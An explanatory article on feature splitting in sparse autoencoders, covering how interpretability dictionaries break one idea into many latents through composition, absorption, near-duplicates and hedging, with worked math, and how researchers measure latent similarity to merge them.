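# Feature splitting: how interpretability tools break one idea into many similar features, and how researchers merge them

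## What does it mean for one idea to be split into many features?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. They use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the network's internal activity into parts, called features, hoping to find one feature for each idea. Often they find several features for one idea, which is called feature splitting. A single feature for a certain kind of text can become three when researchers make the autoencoder larger, and many more when they enlarge it again. To describe how the network represents that idea, they must first decide which features belong together.

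The tool works on activations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At any given point in the network, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the activation passed from one layer to the next has 768 numbers. Inside some layers, each number is the output of a single artificial neuron, so the obvious way to interpret an activation is one neuron at a time.

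Single neurons proved hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties such as "this text is in French") than there are numbers in its activations. Each feature has its own direction, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across those numbers, and the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as most features are absent from most inputs. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add that neurons can also mix features whose directions do not overlap, if those directions do not line up with the neurons.

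### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary. Write $x$ for an activation and $m$ for the number of entries in the dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder first computes how strongly each entry applies to $x$:

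$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix with one row per entry, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result is a list of $m$ numbers, most of them zero. A decoder then adds up the directions of the entries that are left:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1 in the same space as the activations. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss as small as possible over a large set $X$ of activations (about 8 billion in this case):

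$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\Big)$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error, the gap between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the total activity. The researcher sets $\lambda$, and a higher value leaves fewer terms in the sum but makes the copy less accurate. The directions have length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the copy, by halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i$. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values for each input.

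Suppose an SAE rebuilds the activation at the end of "the film was wonderful" as $b_d + 3d_{\text{positive}} + 2d_{\text{film}}$. Two entries are active, and the penalty for this input is $5\lambda$.

A latent is one entry together with its encoder row and decoder direction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) reserves "feature" for a property of the model, which latents may or may not capture. Earlier papers, including one by Bricken and colleagues, use "feature" for both. The name "feature splitting" dates from that time, although strictly speaking it is latents that split.

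Researchers choose the number of latents, called the dictionary size or width, before training. Bricken and colleagues used sizes from 512 to 131,072. One dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million are ever active. Shi and colleagues warn against reading such a figure as a count of the model's features.

L0, the average number of latents active on one input, can grow much more slowly than width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small. The smallest had 768 latents and an L0 of 35.2, and the largest had 98,304 latents and an L0 of 43.9. So a dictionary 128 times as large used only about nine more latents per token. Dividing L0 by width shows that the average latent is active on 4.6% of tokens in the small dictionary and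 about 0.045% in the large one.

Latents therefore activate less often as dictionaries grow, but a rarely active latent can represent something the smaller dictionary missed instead of a piece of an old latent. For example, Leask and colleagues' dictionary of 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", which has no counterpart in their dictionary of 768.

### The base64 latents

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term feature splitting for a pattern they saw in a series of dictionaries for one small model. Their clearest example involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as text with 64 characters. Base64 strings look like random letters and digits, and they are common on web pages.

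In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent was active on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, which together seemed to be active on the same tokens. One responded more to letters and another to digits. These two raised the probability of largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent raised the probability of another digit much less. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to how the tokenizer divides text. Two digits in a row would usually form a single token, so a token with one digit indicates that something other than a digit comes next.

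The remaining latent had no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Following this clue, the researchers decoded the strings on which each latent was most active. The puzzling latent's strings contained stretches of ordinary ASCII text (plain English letters, digits and punctuation), while none of the top strings for the letter and digit latents did. The dictionary had separated base64 that encodes readable text from base64 that does not, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. With 16,384 latents, the dictionary had well over three base64 latents.

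The three latents have similar decoder directions, so they add similar vectors to the reconstruction, but they activate on different inputs. Their encoder rows are also similar, though less so, which helps each latent stay off when another should be active. Bricken and colleagues found such clusters throughout their dictionaries, and conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return a set of "true features" that smaller dictionaries only approximate.

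Features sometimes merge as well as split when a dictionary grows. The same researchers traced latents for technical prose across the three dictionary sizes. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The largest had more specific versions, including one for machine learning, which favoured "dataset" and "classifier"; one for abstract algebra and topology, which favoured "quotient" and "subgroup"; and one for gravitation and field theory, which favoured "Lagrangian". But some latents in the larger dictionaries descended from more than one latent in the smaller ones.

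### Positive sentiment in GPT-2 small

Base64 is a convenient case because a computer can check whether text is base64. Most ideas that people want to find in a model, such as positive sentiment, are vaguer. GPT-2 small has many latents that appear to be about positive sentiment.

Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each latent of many SAEs, hosts dictionaries of several widths for layer 8 of this model. In the one with 24,576 latents, latent 1289 is labeled "positive sentiments related to experiences or feelings of enjoyment" and is active on 0.072% of tokens. Neuronpedia also lists the tokens whose probability a latent's direction raises most. For latent 1289, these include "seeing", "watching", "reading" and "hearing", as well as "Flavoring", for no evident reason.

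The same dictionary contains other latents with very similar labels, and so do its smaller and larger relatives:

| Width | Latent | Label | Tokens it makes more likely | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,576 | latent 23335 | "words and phrases that encourage enjoyment and appreciation of experiences" | pleasures, enjoyment, leisure, thrill | 0.119% |
| 24,576 | latent 11221 | "adjectives conveying positive characteristics" | indeed, sounding, thing, behaved | 0.281% |
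| 24,576 | latent 21772 | "positive adjectives related to quality" | word endings: -ainment, -astic, -ournament | 0.050% |
| 24,576 | latent 17869 | "positive adjectives related to stories and emotional expressions" | full stops and other sentence endings | 1.360% |
| 24,576 | latent 8240 | "sentence fragments or short phrases with a positive or motivational tone" | swear words, "ALWAYS", "atheists" | 1.182% |
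| 3,072 | latent 1595 | "positive words and phrases, possibly related to favorable outcomes or aspects" | reinforcement, outlook, feedback, attitude | 0.809% |
| 3,072 | latent 1710 | "words related to quotes or praises that convey a strong positive sentiment" | word endings: -arantine, -inoa, -ipped | 0.531% |
| 49,152 | latent 43151 | "phrases that express positive sentiments about various subjects" | preserving, achieving, donating, quitting | 0.044% |

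Latents 1289 and 23335 are plausibly fragments of one idea. Both seem to respond to talk of enjoyment, but they seem to differ in grammar. The tokens for latent 1289 would follow "I enjoyed" as verbs (watching, reading), while those for latent 23335 would follow it as nouns (the leisure, the thrill). If so, the dictionary splits one idea into two latents according to the kind of word that comes next.

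Several labels in the rest of the table do not fit their latents' effects. Language models wrote the labels automatically (GPT-3.5-turbo in most cases, GPT-4o-mini in the others). One latent labeled as having a motivational tone promotes swear words. The latent for "quotes or praises" promotes the endings of "quarantine", "quinoa" and "quipped", so it probably has more to do with the letters "qu" than with praise. Latent 1595 may detect little more than the word "positive", since the words it promotes, "reinforcement", "outlook", "feedback" and "attitude", all commonly follow that word. It may therefore not be the broad parent of the whole group, even though it comes from a smaller dictionary and is active more often than most of the others.

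Searching for latents by label can make splitting look worse than it is, and it can miss fragments whose labels use other words. Two latents that share a label, even an accurate one, may not have similar directions or be active on similar text.

### Four cases that look alike

Even when several latents concern one idea, they can relate to it in different ways. Suppose a small dictionary for a model that reads customer reviews has a single latent, P, that is active on every favourable remark. A researcher trains a larger dictionary on the same activations and finds several latents in place of P.

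The larger dictionary may have divided P into meaningful kinds. One latent is active on enjoyment ("we loved every minute"), another on admiration ("a superb doctor") and another on gratitude ("thank you all so much"). A person can name the rule for each, and together they cover what P covered. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as a case where the set of inputs for the broad latent is roughly the union of the sets for the narrow ones, which barely overlap. If the narrow sets overlapped heavily, many latents would be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

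Suvorikova and colleagues give an idealised version in symbols. Let the broad latent have activity $z(x)$ and direction $d$, and divide all inputs into separate groups $A_1, \dots, A_\nu$. Narrow latent $i$ has activity $z(x)$ on inputs in $A_i$ and zero elsewhere, with the same direction $d$. Every input belongs to exactly one group, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\nu} z(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in A_i]\, d = z(x)\, d$$

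and the narrow latents together add exactly what the broad one did. In this ideal case a researcher can recover P by adding the fragments up.

Splitting one idea into several latents can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied latents that detect the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In one dictionary they found a latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. They did not regard this as a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to identify and some purposes call for the finer distinction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents splitting as more of a problem. In its example, a latent for punctuation marks splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, and no latent for punctuation in general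 remains, even though the general category may be what matters for the model's behaviour.

In other cases the fragments are near-duplicates. Two latents both respond to favourable remarks and promote the same words, and nobody can find a rule that decides which one is active on "great service" and which on "lovely service". The loss allows this because, in the idealised split above, an arbitrary division has the same reconstruction error and penalty as a meaningful one.

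Shi and colleagues report an extreme case from work by Braun and colleagues in 2024, in which an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to a cluster around a single direction. Another kind of SAE, which Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the model's output, used two. Disturbing that direction had almost no effect on the output, except at the first token of a text, so the model probably did not need hundreds of distinctions there. This does not prove that the 593 latents were all the same, because differences can be missed. For example, the ASCII latent for base64 would also have seemed no different from other base64 latents until someone decoded the strings.

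Absorption is harder to notice because P still appears to be a general latent for positive sentiment. It is active on "wonderful", "excellent" and almost every other favourable word, but not on "delicious", an exception that its label does not predict. A latent for the word "delicious" is active there instead, and its direction now includes the direction for positive sentiment.

Chanin and colleagues found this in a latent for words that start with S, which was active on most such words but not on "short". Another latent, for the word "short" in its various spellings, was active instead. Its direction matched the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as well as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When they removed this latent's contribution, the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short" fell sharply. When they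 first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction and then repeated the test, the effect was no longer significant. The information about the first letter had therefore moved into the latent for "short". Bricken and colleagues had found something similar a year earlier. Their main latent for Arabic script was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic latent was active in exactly those places.

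Because of absorption, adding up the fragments does not cleanly recover the idea. If a researcher groups the "delicious" latent with P, the group covers the remarks P missed, but it also includes whatever else the model represents about that word, such as food and taste.

Finally, in composition, the larger dictionary combines two ideas that vary independently. It has a latent for favourable remarks about food, another for unfavourable remarks about food, another for favourable remarks about staff, and so on, but none for favourable remarks in general or for food in general. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and uses two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary can hold nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one for the same square. Leask and colleagues also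 broke the directions of existing latents into simpler parts. For example, they split a latent for Albert Einstein into components for scientists, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital E.

The border between composition and a division into kinds is not sharp. A latent for praise of food is a kind of praise to someone who studies sentiment, and a combination of praise and food to someone who also cares about food. One practical test is to compare the latent's direction with those in a smaller dictionary. If it split from a single latent, its direction should be close to that latent's and to no other. Leask and colleagues found latents in their larger dictionaries that lay close to several latents in the smaller one, as a combination would. If the latent for praise of food is a combination, it belongs with both the sentiment latents and the food latents, so a researcher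 who sorts the dictionary into separate groups has to leave it out of one of them.

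## Why does training an SAE produce fragments?

The training loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty on activity, and neither term penalizes the number of latents in the dictionary. Training therefore uses extra latents in whatever way lowers the error or the activity, whether or not they match features of the model. Combinations and absorbing latents lower the activity, while near-duplicates mostly lower the error. When a dictionary has too few latents, the same loss instead merges features that the model represents separately.

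### Composition

Take the blue square from the example with three colours and three shapes. Suppose the model represents blue with a direction $c$ and square with a direction $s$, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other, so that the activation is $c + s$. The dictionary with six latents rebuilds it with the blue latent and the square latent, both at activity 1. The dictionary with nine has a latent for blue squares, whose direction points halfway between $c$ and $s$. The sum $c + s$ has length $\sqrt{2}$ and a decoder direction has length 1, so this latent needs an activity of $\sqrt{2}$:

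$$c + s = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{c+s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The penalty on the sum of the activities, known as the L1 penalty, falls from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$, and the copy is still exact. But the dictionary needs three more latents, and the number of extra latents rises quickly with the number of ideas. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, pointed out that learning combinations can also keep an SAE from learning other features. Suppose a model has two common features that often appear together and a third that is rare, and a researcher trains an SAE with three latents. The SAE may learn one latent for each common feature and one for the pair, leaving none for the rare feature. If every feature has strength 1, the combined latent reduces the loss by about $0.59\lambda$ each time the pair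 appears, while a latent for the rare feature would reduce it by about $1 - \lambda$ each time that feature appears. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined latent reduces the total loss more if the pair is more than about 15 times as common as the rare feature.

With more latents, the SAE could represent the third feature, but Till expected training to spend many of them on further combinations. Each latent has a fixed direction, so it fits only one ratio between the strengths of the two features. If blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5, a latent halfway between the two feature directions leaves a squared error of 0.125. A wider dictionary can reduce this error by using several latents for the same pair, each with a slightly different ratio. Someone reading their labels would see these latents as near-duplicates.

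Till used this argument to reinterpret the latents for "the" in different kinds of technical prose. The model might have one feature for the word "the", another for mathematical writing and a third for physics, while the SAE has one latent for "the" in mathematics and another for "the" in physics. If the three feature directions are at right angles, the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The latents would form a cluster because they share a component, even if the model has no feature for either pair. Latents in larger dictionaries could add a third component, such as topology, and so seem more specific.

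The first experiment on this idea gave weaker support than it seemed to. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), Anders, Neo and colleagues made inputs that each contained one feature from each of two pairs, and trained a tiny network to compress them into two numbers. SAEs trained on those two numbers mostly learned combinations of features. Some did so even when three quarters of the inputs contained only a single feature. But in the first version of the data, the two features always had equal strength, so every point lay on one of two diagonals. A commenter objected that combinations were the natural description of such data, and Anders agreed. Two pairs are also a special case because they have as many combinations as separate features (four), so learning the combinations takes no extra latents.

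*Broken Latents* (2024) reports a cleaner test with four features at right angles, each present in 20% of inputs independently of the others, and an SAE with eight latents. Ideally, four latents would match the features and four would never be active. The SAE learned the four features, but it also learned a duplicate of one and a combination of two others, which left only two latents that were never active. The two combined features appeared together by chance in just 4% of inputs, but that was enough to make a separate latent for the combination worthwhile.

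In language models the true features are unknown, so the evidence is less direct. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 small SAE instead of on activations. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. According to Shi and colleagues, these reconstructions explained 55% of the variance in 49,152 directions. Many latents in the first SAE therefore share simpler parts, as they would if they were combinations. Shi and colleagues add that the test covers only the directions, so it does not show that the model uses the parts separately.

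### Absorption

If two features can appear separately or together, an SAE needs three latents to give each case its own. If one feature never appears without the other, only two cases remain, so two latents are enough. Absorption can therefore occur even when the dictionary has exactly as many latents as the model has features.

Suppose that the word "delicious" always comes with positive sentiment. Let $u$ be the direction for positive sentiment and $v$ the direction for everything else the model represents about "delicious", both of length 1 and at right angles. Researchers call the broader feature the parent and the narrower one the child. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents with a setting $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

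$$f_1(x) = \text{ReLU}\big((u - \delta v)\cdot x\big), \qquad d_1 = u$$

$$f_2(x) = \text{ReLU}(v\cdot x), \qquad d_2 = v + \delta u$$

At $\delta = 0$, each latent matches one feature. At $\delta = 1$, the sentiment latent's encoder subtracts the "delicious" direction, and the "delicious" latent's decoder includes the sentiment direction.

For a favourable remark without the word, the activation is $u$. The sentiment latent has activity 1 and the other has activity 0, so the copy is exact. For a remark with the word, the activation is $u + v$. The sentiment latent then has activity $1 - \delta$ and the "delicious" latent has activity 1, which gives

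$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$$

The copy is exact for every value of $\delta$. If $p$ is the share of inputs with other favourable remarks and $q$ the share with "delicious", the average penalty is

$$\lambda\big(p + q(2-\delta)\big)$$

It falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so training can lower the loss by silencing the sentiment latent on "delicious".

This version overstates the saving, because $d_2$ grows to length $\sqrt{2}$. If every decoder direction must have length 1, the activity of the "delicious" latent has to rise to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to compensate. The total activity on "delicious" is then $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls as $\delta$ increases, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, the same saving as for the blue square.

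Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only the solutions in this one family, so a quite different solution might have a lower loss. Chanin and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs on artificial data. The data had four features at right angles to each other, and the SAE had four latents. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one of the rarer features appear only with the common one, still in 5% of inputs. After this change, the latent for the common feature did not activate when the rarer one was present, and the latent for the rarer one combined both features' directions. The other two latents stayed correct.

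Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary slightly, its latent stayed weakly active on some of the child's inputs. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent had activity 1.27 and the parent's 0.22. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the parent's latent switched off. The child's latent adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so the parent's latent has to supply any of the parent's direction that is still missing. Partial absorption also occurred when the child appeared with the parent only 95% of the time. The parent's latent then had activity 0.67 on inputs with both features and 1.00 on inputs with the parent alone.

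SAEs without an L1 penalty also absorb features. Chanin and colleagues tested a design that keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, with an average of $k$ per input. They used 12 features and set $k$ to 2. The feature frequencies they chose give an average of 2.14 active features per input, slightly more than $k$ allows. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed per input to 1.90, which frees capacity for other features and lowers the error. The experiment does not show whether absorption would still occur if $k$ were high enough for every active feature.

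Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ. The sentiment latent subtracts "delicious" when it reads an activation but not when it writes to the copy. *Broken Latents* describes SAEs with tied weights, in which each latent must use the same direction for reading and writing. On the artificial data with a parent and a child, tying removed absorption completely. Tying also worked when the SAE had more latents than features. On the four independent features, a tied SAE with eight latents learned exactly those features and left the other four latents unused. But the researchers found similar problems when they trained tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. They suspected that these SAEs had fewer latents than the model has features, and tying does not help in that case, as described below.

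### Near-duplicates

Neither saving explains why an SAE would have one latent for "great service" and another for "lovely service". Suppose every activation with positive sentiment lay on a single ray $t\,d$, where the direction $d$ is fixed and the strength $t$ varies. Dividing the inputs among several latents with the same direction would then leave the error and the penalty unchanged, as in the idealised split described earlier.

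No encoder can separate two inputs that have the same strength on the same ray, because their activations are identical. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* explains that a ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Along a single ray, such a latent can at most separate strong sentiment from weak. If one latent is active on "great service" and another on "lovely service", the activations must differ in some other way.

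Two latents could also share the ray, each active at half strength. This leaves the L1 penalty unchanged, so nothing in the loss removes a duplicate that arises by chance. An SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest activations does discourage duplicates, because the pair takes up two of the $k$ places instead of one.

Small differences in direction are enough to make a split worthwhile. Suppose the activations for "great" and "lovely" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. A shared latent halfway between them misses 5% of the squared length of each. With two latents, the error disappears and each input still has only one active latent. That latent's activation rises from about 0.97 to 1, but for any realistic $\lambda$ the sparsity penalty increases by less than the error falls. In a small dictionary, using the second latent for another feature may reduce the loss more, but in a large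 one, this split can be the best use left.

*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) proves a version of this for models that process two kinds of input, such as text and images. Suppose the model has $n$ concepts and represents each concept with a different direction for each kind of input. As features become very rare, an SAE with at least $2n$ latents minimises the leading part of the loss by giving every concept two latents, one for each direction. These latents match the model's directions, but a person would count only half as many ideas.

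The differences in direction need not mean anything. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 test in which Makelov and colleagues used data scattered at random around two centres in 100-dimensional space. The data had only two features, but a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary for every penalty weight up to about 7. The extra latents fitted the random scatter, which no label could describe. Makelov and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small had a simple either-or property, concerning the position of a name in a sentence, which was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no evident theme, and the sets barely overlapped.

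In the extreme case, an SAE could have a separate latent for every activation. A commenter on Till's post observed that with unlimited width and data, an SAE could reach perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity while discarding all the structure in the data. Till doubted that a single encoder layer could keep latents from responding to neighbouring directions, but the example still shows that a lower loss does not always mean better features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also predicts fragments when a dictionary is large compared with the number of dimensions in which the activations really vary.

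Other latents seem to be duplicates because they affect the model's output in the same way. The usual loss compares activations without measuring how later layers use them, so a difference the model never uses counts as much as one that changes its next word. Training can therefore separate two directions even if both make "wonderful" more likely. The 593 latents that Braun and colleagues found around one direction fit this explanation, since an SAE trained to preserve the model's output needed only two.

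### Curved features

Some ideas vary continuously, and a model may represent them with a curve of directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one dimension, which they define as features that cannot be broken into lower-dimensional ones that are either independent or never appear together. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the results, days of the week, months and years lie on circles in GPT-2 small, as do days and months in the larger Mistral 7B.

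An SAE has only straight directions, so it can cover a circle with many latents that each handle a short arc. Suppose the circle has radius 1, the latents are evenly spaced around it, and only the nearest one is active. The average squared error, as a share of the squared length of the activation, is then:

| Latents around the circle | Average error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
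| 32 | 0.3% |

Each doubling of the number of latents divides the error by about four, so adding latents keeps reducing the error, though by less each time. Four latents, pointing in both directions along two axes, can rebuild every point on the circle exactly if two of them may be active at once. But their total activity averages 1.27, compared with about 1 for a single nearby latent. Once $\lambda$ is above about 0.05, 16 latents that each cover an arc of the circle give a lower loss than these four. The sparsity penalty therefore favours many narrow latents over a few that together describe the whole circle.

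Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using five SAE designs. A few latents together could have spanned each curve, but the reconstruction kept improving long after the latents outnumbered the dimensions. Individual latents responded most to one part of a curve and less to the neighbouring parts. Among the latents for years, some responded to a decade and others to the last digit. Many of them overlapped, so they did not divide the curve into separate pieces.

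It is less certain that the model itself uses each of these shapes as a single feature. Engels and colleagues copied only the circular part of an activation from one prompt to another in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and this had most of the effect of copying the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 small also has clear circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, and the researchers did not test whether it uses the circles. Prieto and colleagues (2026) produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. Circles for days also don't establish that positive sentiment has a curved shape. If it does, for example because the direction changes gradually from mild approval to delight, we would expect an SAE to produce latents with nearly the same label.

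### Hedging in small dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that using fewer latents causes a different problem. If an SAE has no latent to spare for a feature, it mixes part of that feature into the latents of correlated features, an effect the paper calls feature hedging.

Suppose an SAE has only one latent for the parent and child described above. Its direction can match $u$ exactly or lean towards $v$ by an angle $\theta$. If $p$ is again the share of inputs with the parent alone and $q$ the share with both, the average squared error is

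$$p\sin^2\theta + q\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

Tilting the direction slightly towards $v$ adds very little error on the first kind of input, since $\sin^2\theta$ is tiny for small angles, and removes much more error on the second. The total error is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2q/p$, so the best direction is exactly $u$ only if the child never appears.

In one experiment, the parent was present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always with the parent. For these frequencies, the formula gives an angle of about 13 degrees. At that angle, the error on inputs with both features drops from 1 to 0.55, while the error on inputs with the parent alone rises only from 0 to 0.05. The latent should therefore contain about 0.24 times as much $v$ as $u$, and the ratio in the trained SAE was about a quarter.

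A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent this, because the child never appeared without the parent and so never made the latent active more often. If the child sometimes appeared alone, a strong penalty prevented it. When two features tended not to appear together, the latent for one contained a negative amount of the other, and the penalty again made no difference. When the SAE had a latent for each feature, it learned both correctly even if they were correlated, unless one always appeared with the other.

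Hedging also explains why tying the weights failed. *Broken Latents* describes a tied SAE with five latents for 20 features. When the features were independent, the SAE learned the five that contributed most to the error. The researchers then picked two of these five and made a weaker feature appear whenever either one did. The latents for the pair each took on part of the weaker feature. Each also took on a negative amount of the other feature in the pair, probably because the weaker feature would otherwise have been counted twice when both features in the pair were present.

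*Feature Hedging* describes a test for hedging in language models. The researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, along with a copy without the new latents, on the same text. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, those parts should disappear. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. They tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents. The shift was far larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even the largest showed some. In one case they added a single latent, which responded to code that loads style sheets on web pages. The existing latent that changed most was for the HTML attribute "rel", which mainly appears in such code.

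Widening the dictionary therefore worsens absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity, but reduces hedging, which comes from the reconstruction term. In a small dictionary for customer reviews, a latent for praise may contain some of the direction for food because many reviews praise food. In a large one, the praise latent may have a clean direction but fail to activate on "delicious". Shi and colleagues caution that a merged latent is not always an error, since the model itself may merge correlated features, in which case the SAE is describing the model correctly.

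### The effect of L0

A poorly chosen L0 can cause errors even if the dictionary has a latent for every feature. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low, and mix features in more arbitrary ways when it is too high. They concluded that many commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

Suppose a remark contains both praise and food, but the SAE can use only one latent. If each feature has its own latent, the copy will leave one out. A latent that combines them gives a more accurate copy, and so does a praise latent that includes some of the food direction, for the same reason as in a small dictionary. A low L0 also favours absorption, because an inactive parent latent leaves room for another latent. In the first-letter tests on Gemma 2 2B, splitting and absorption were more common in sparser SAEs. In the *Feature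 Hedging* tests, sparser SAEs also showed more hedging, at least in the design that limits the average number of active latents, but L0 had much less effect than width.

If L0 is too high, the limit no longer forces latents to match single features. Let $a$ be the direction for praise and $b$ the direction for food, and suppose the SAE has learned the mixed directions $a - 0.2b$ and $b - 0.2a$. It can still rebuild praise alone:

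$$a \approx 1.04\,(a - 0.2b) + 0.21\,(b - 0.2a)$$

This takes two latents where one would be enough. An SAE that is always allowed two active latents isn't penalized for using the second, so its loss is no higher than with the correct directions. The food latent is then active on remarks that have nothing to do with food. In the first-letter tests, latents in SAEs with a high L0 were indeed active on many words with the wrong first letter, while those in SAEs with a low L0 were inactive on many words with the right first letter.

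The best L0 would depend on how many features are present in an average activation, which nobody knows for a language model. It may also differ between features. Chanin and colleagues found that latents for rare letters such as Z matched the letter best at the lowest L0 they tested, while latents for other letters matched best at an L0 of around 30 to 50. A single L0 for the whole dictionary can therefore be too low for some features and too high for others.

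## How do researchers decide that two latents are the same feature?

Researchers usually calculate a similarity score for each pair of latents and treat pairs above a cut-off as the same feature. They do this because labels are a poor guide to which latents belong together, as the GPT-2 latents for positive sentiment showed. The result depends on what the score compares, where the cut-off is and how the researcher turns matching pairs into groups.

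### Measures of similarity

The cheapest measure is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions. Since each direction has length 1, this is

$$\text{decoder}(j,k) = d_j\cdot d_k$$

Researchers can compare the directions of two latents using only the SAEs' weights, without running the model on any text. Leask and colleagues chose this method partly for that reason. It works only for SAEs trained at the same place in the same model, because directions from different models have no axes in common.

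Activation similarity compares the inputs on which the latents are active, and how strongly:

$$\rho(j,k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j(x)\,f_k(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j(x)^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k(x)^2]}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large sample of activations. The result is 1 if the two activities are always proportional, and 0 if the latents are never active together. Suvorikova and colleagues use this version, while Bricken and colleagues used the ordinary correlation, which first subtracts each latent's average activity. For latents that are active on less than 1% of tokens, the two versions give almost the same number.

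To trace latents from one dictionary size to the next, Bricken and colleagues used a variant called masked cosine similarity. Let $S_j$ be the set of inputs on which latent $j$ is active. The calculation runs once on $S_j$ alone and once on $S_k$ alone, and the higher result counts:

$$\text{masked}(j,k)=\max_{S\in\{S_j,\,S_k\}}\frac{\sum_{x\in S} f_j(x)\,f_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x\in S} f_j(x)^2\;\sum_{x\in S} f_k(x)^2}}$$

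Causal similarity compares what the latents do to the model's output. Let $y(x)$ be the model's scores for every possible next token when the activation is $x$. Removing latent $j$ changes these scores by

$$e_j(x)=y\big(x-f_j(x)\,d_j\big)-y(x)$$

and the similarity of two latents is

$$\text{causal}(j,k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j(x)\cdot e_k(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k(x)\rVert^2}}$$

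This is the most expensive of the four formulas, since the rest of the model has to run again for every latent removed.

Researchers can also compare written explanations, but there is no standard formula, and Suvorikova and colleagues leave this method out of their analysis. Bricken and colleagues scored each latent's explanation separately. Anthropic's Claude wrote a description of a latent from example tokens, then used only that description to predict the latent's activity on 540 other tokens. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activity. To compare two latents, a researcher could correlate $g_j(x)$, the activity predicted from the description of latent $j$, with $f_k(x)$, the actual activity of latent $k$. A high correlation would mean that one description fits both latents.

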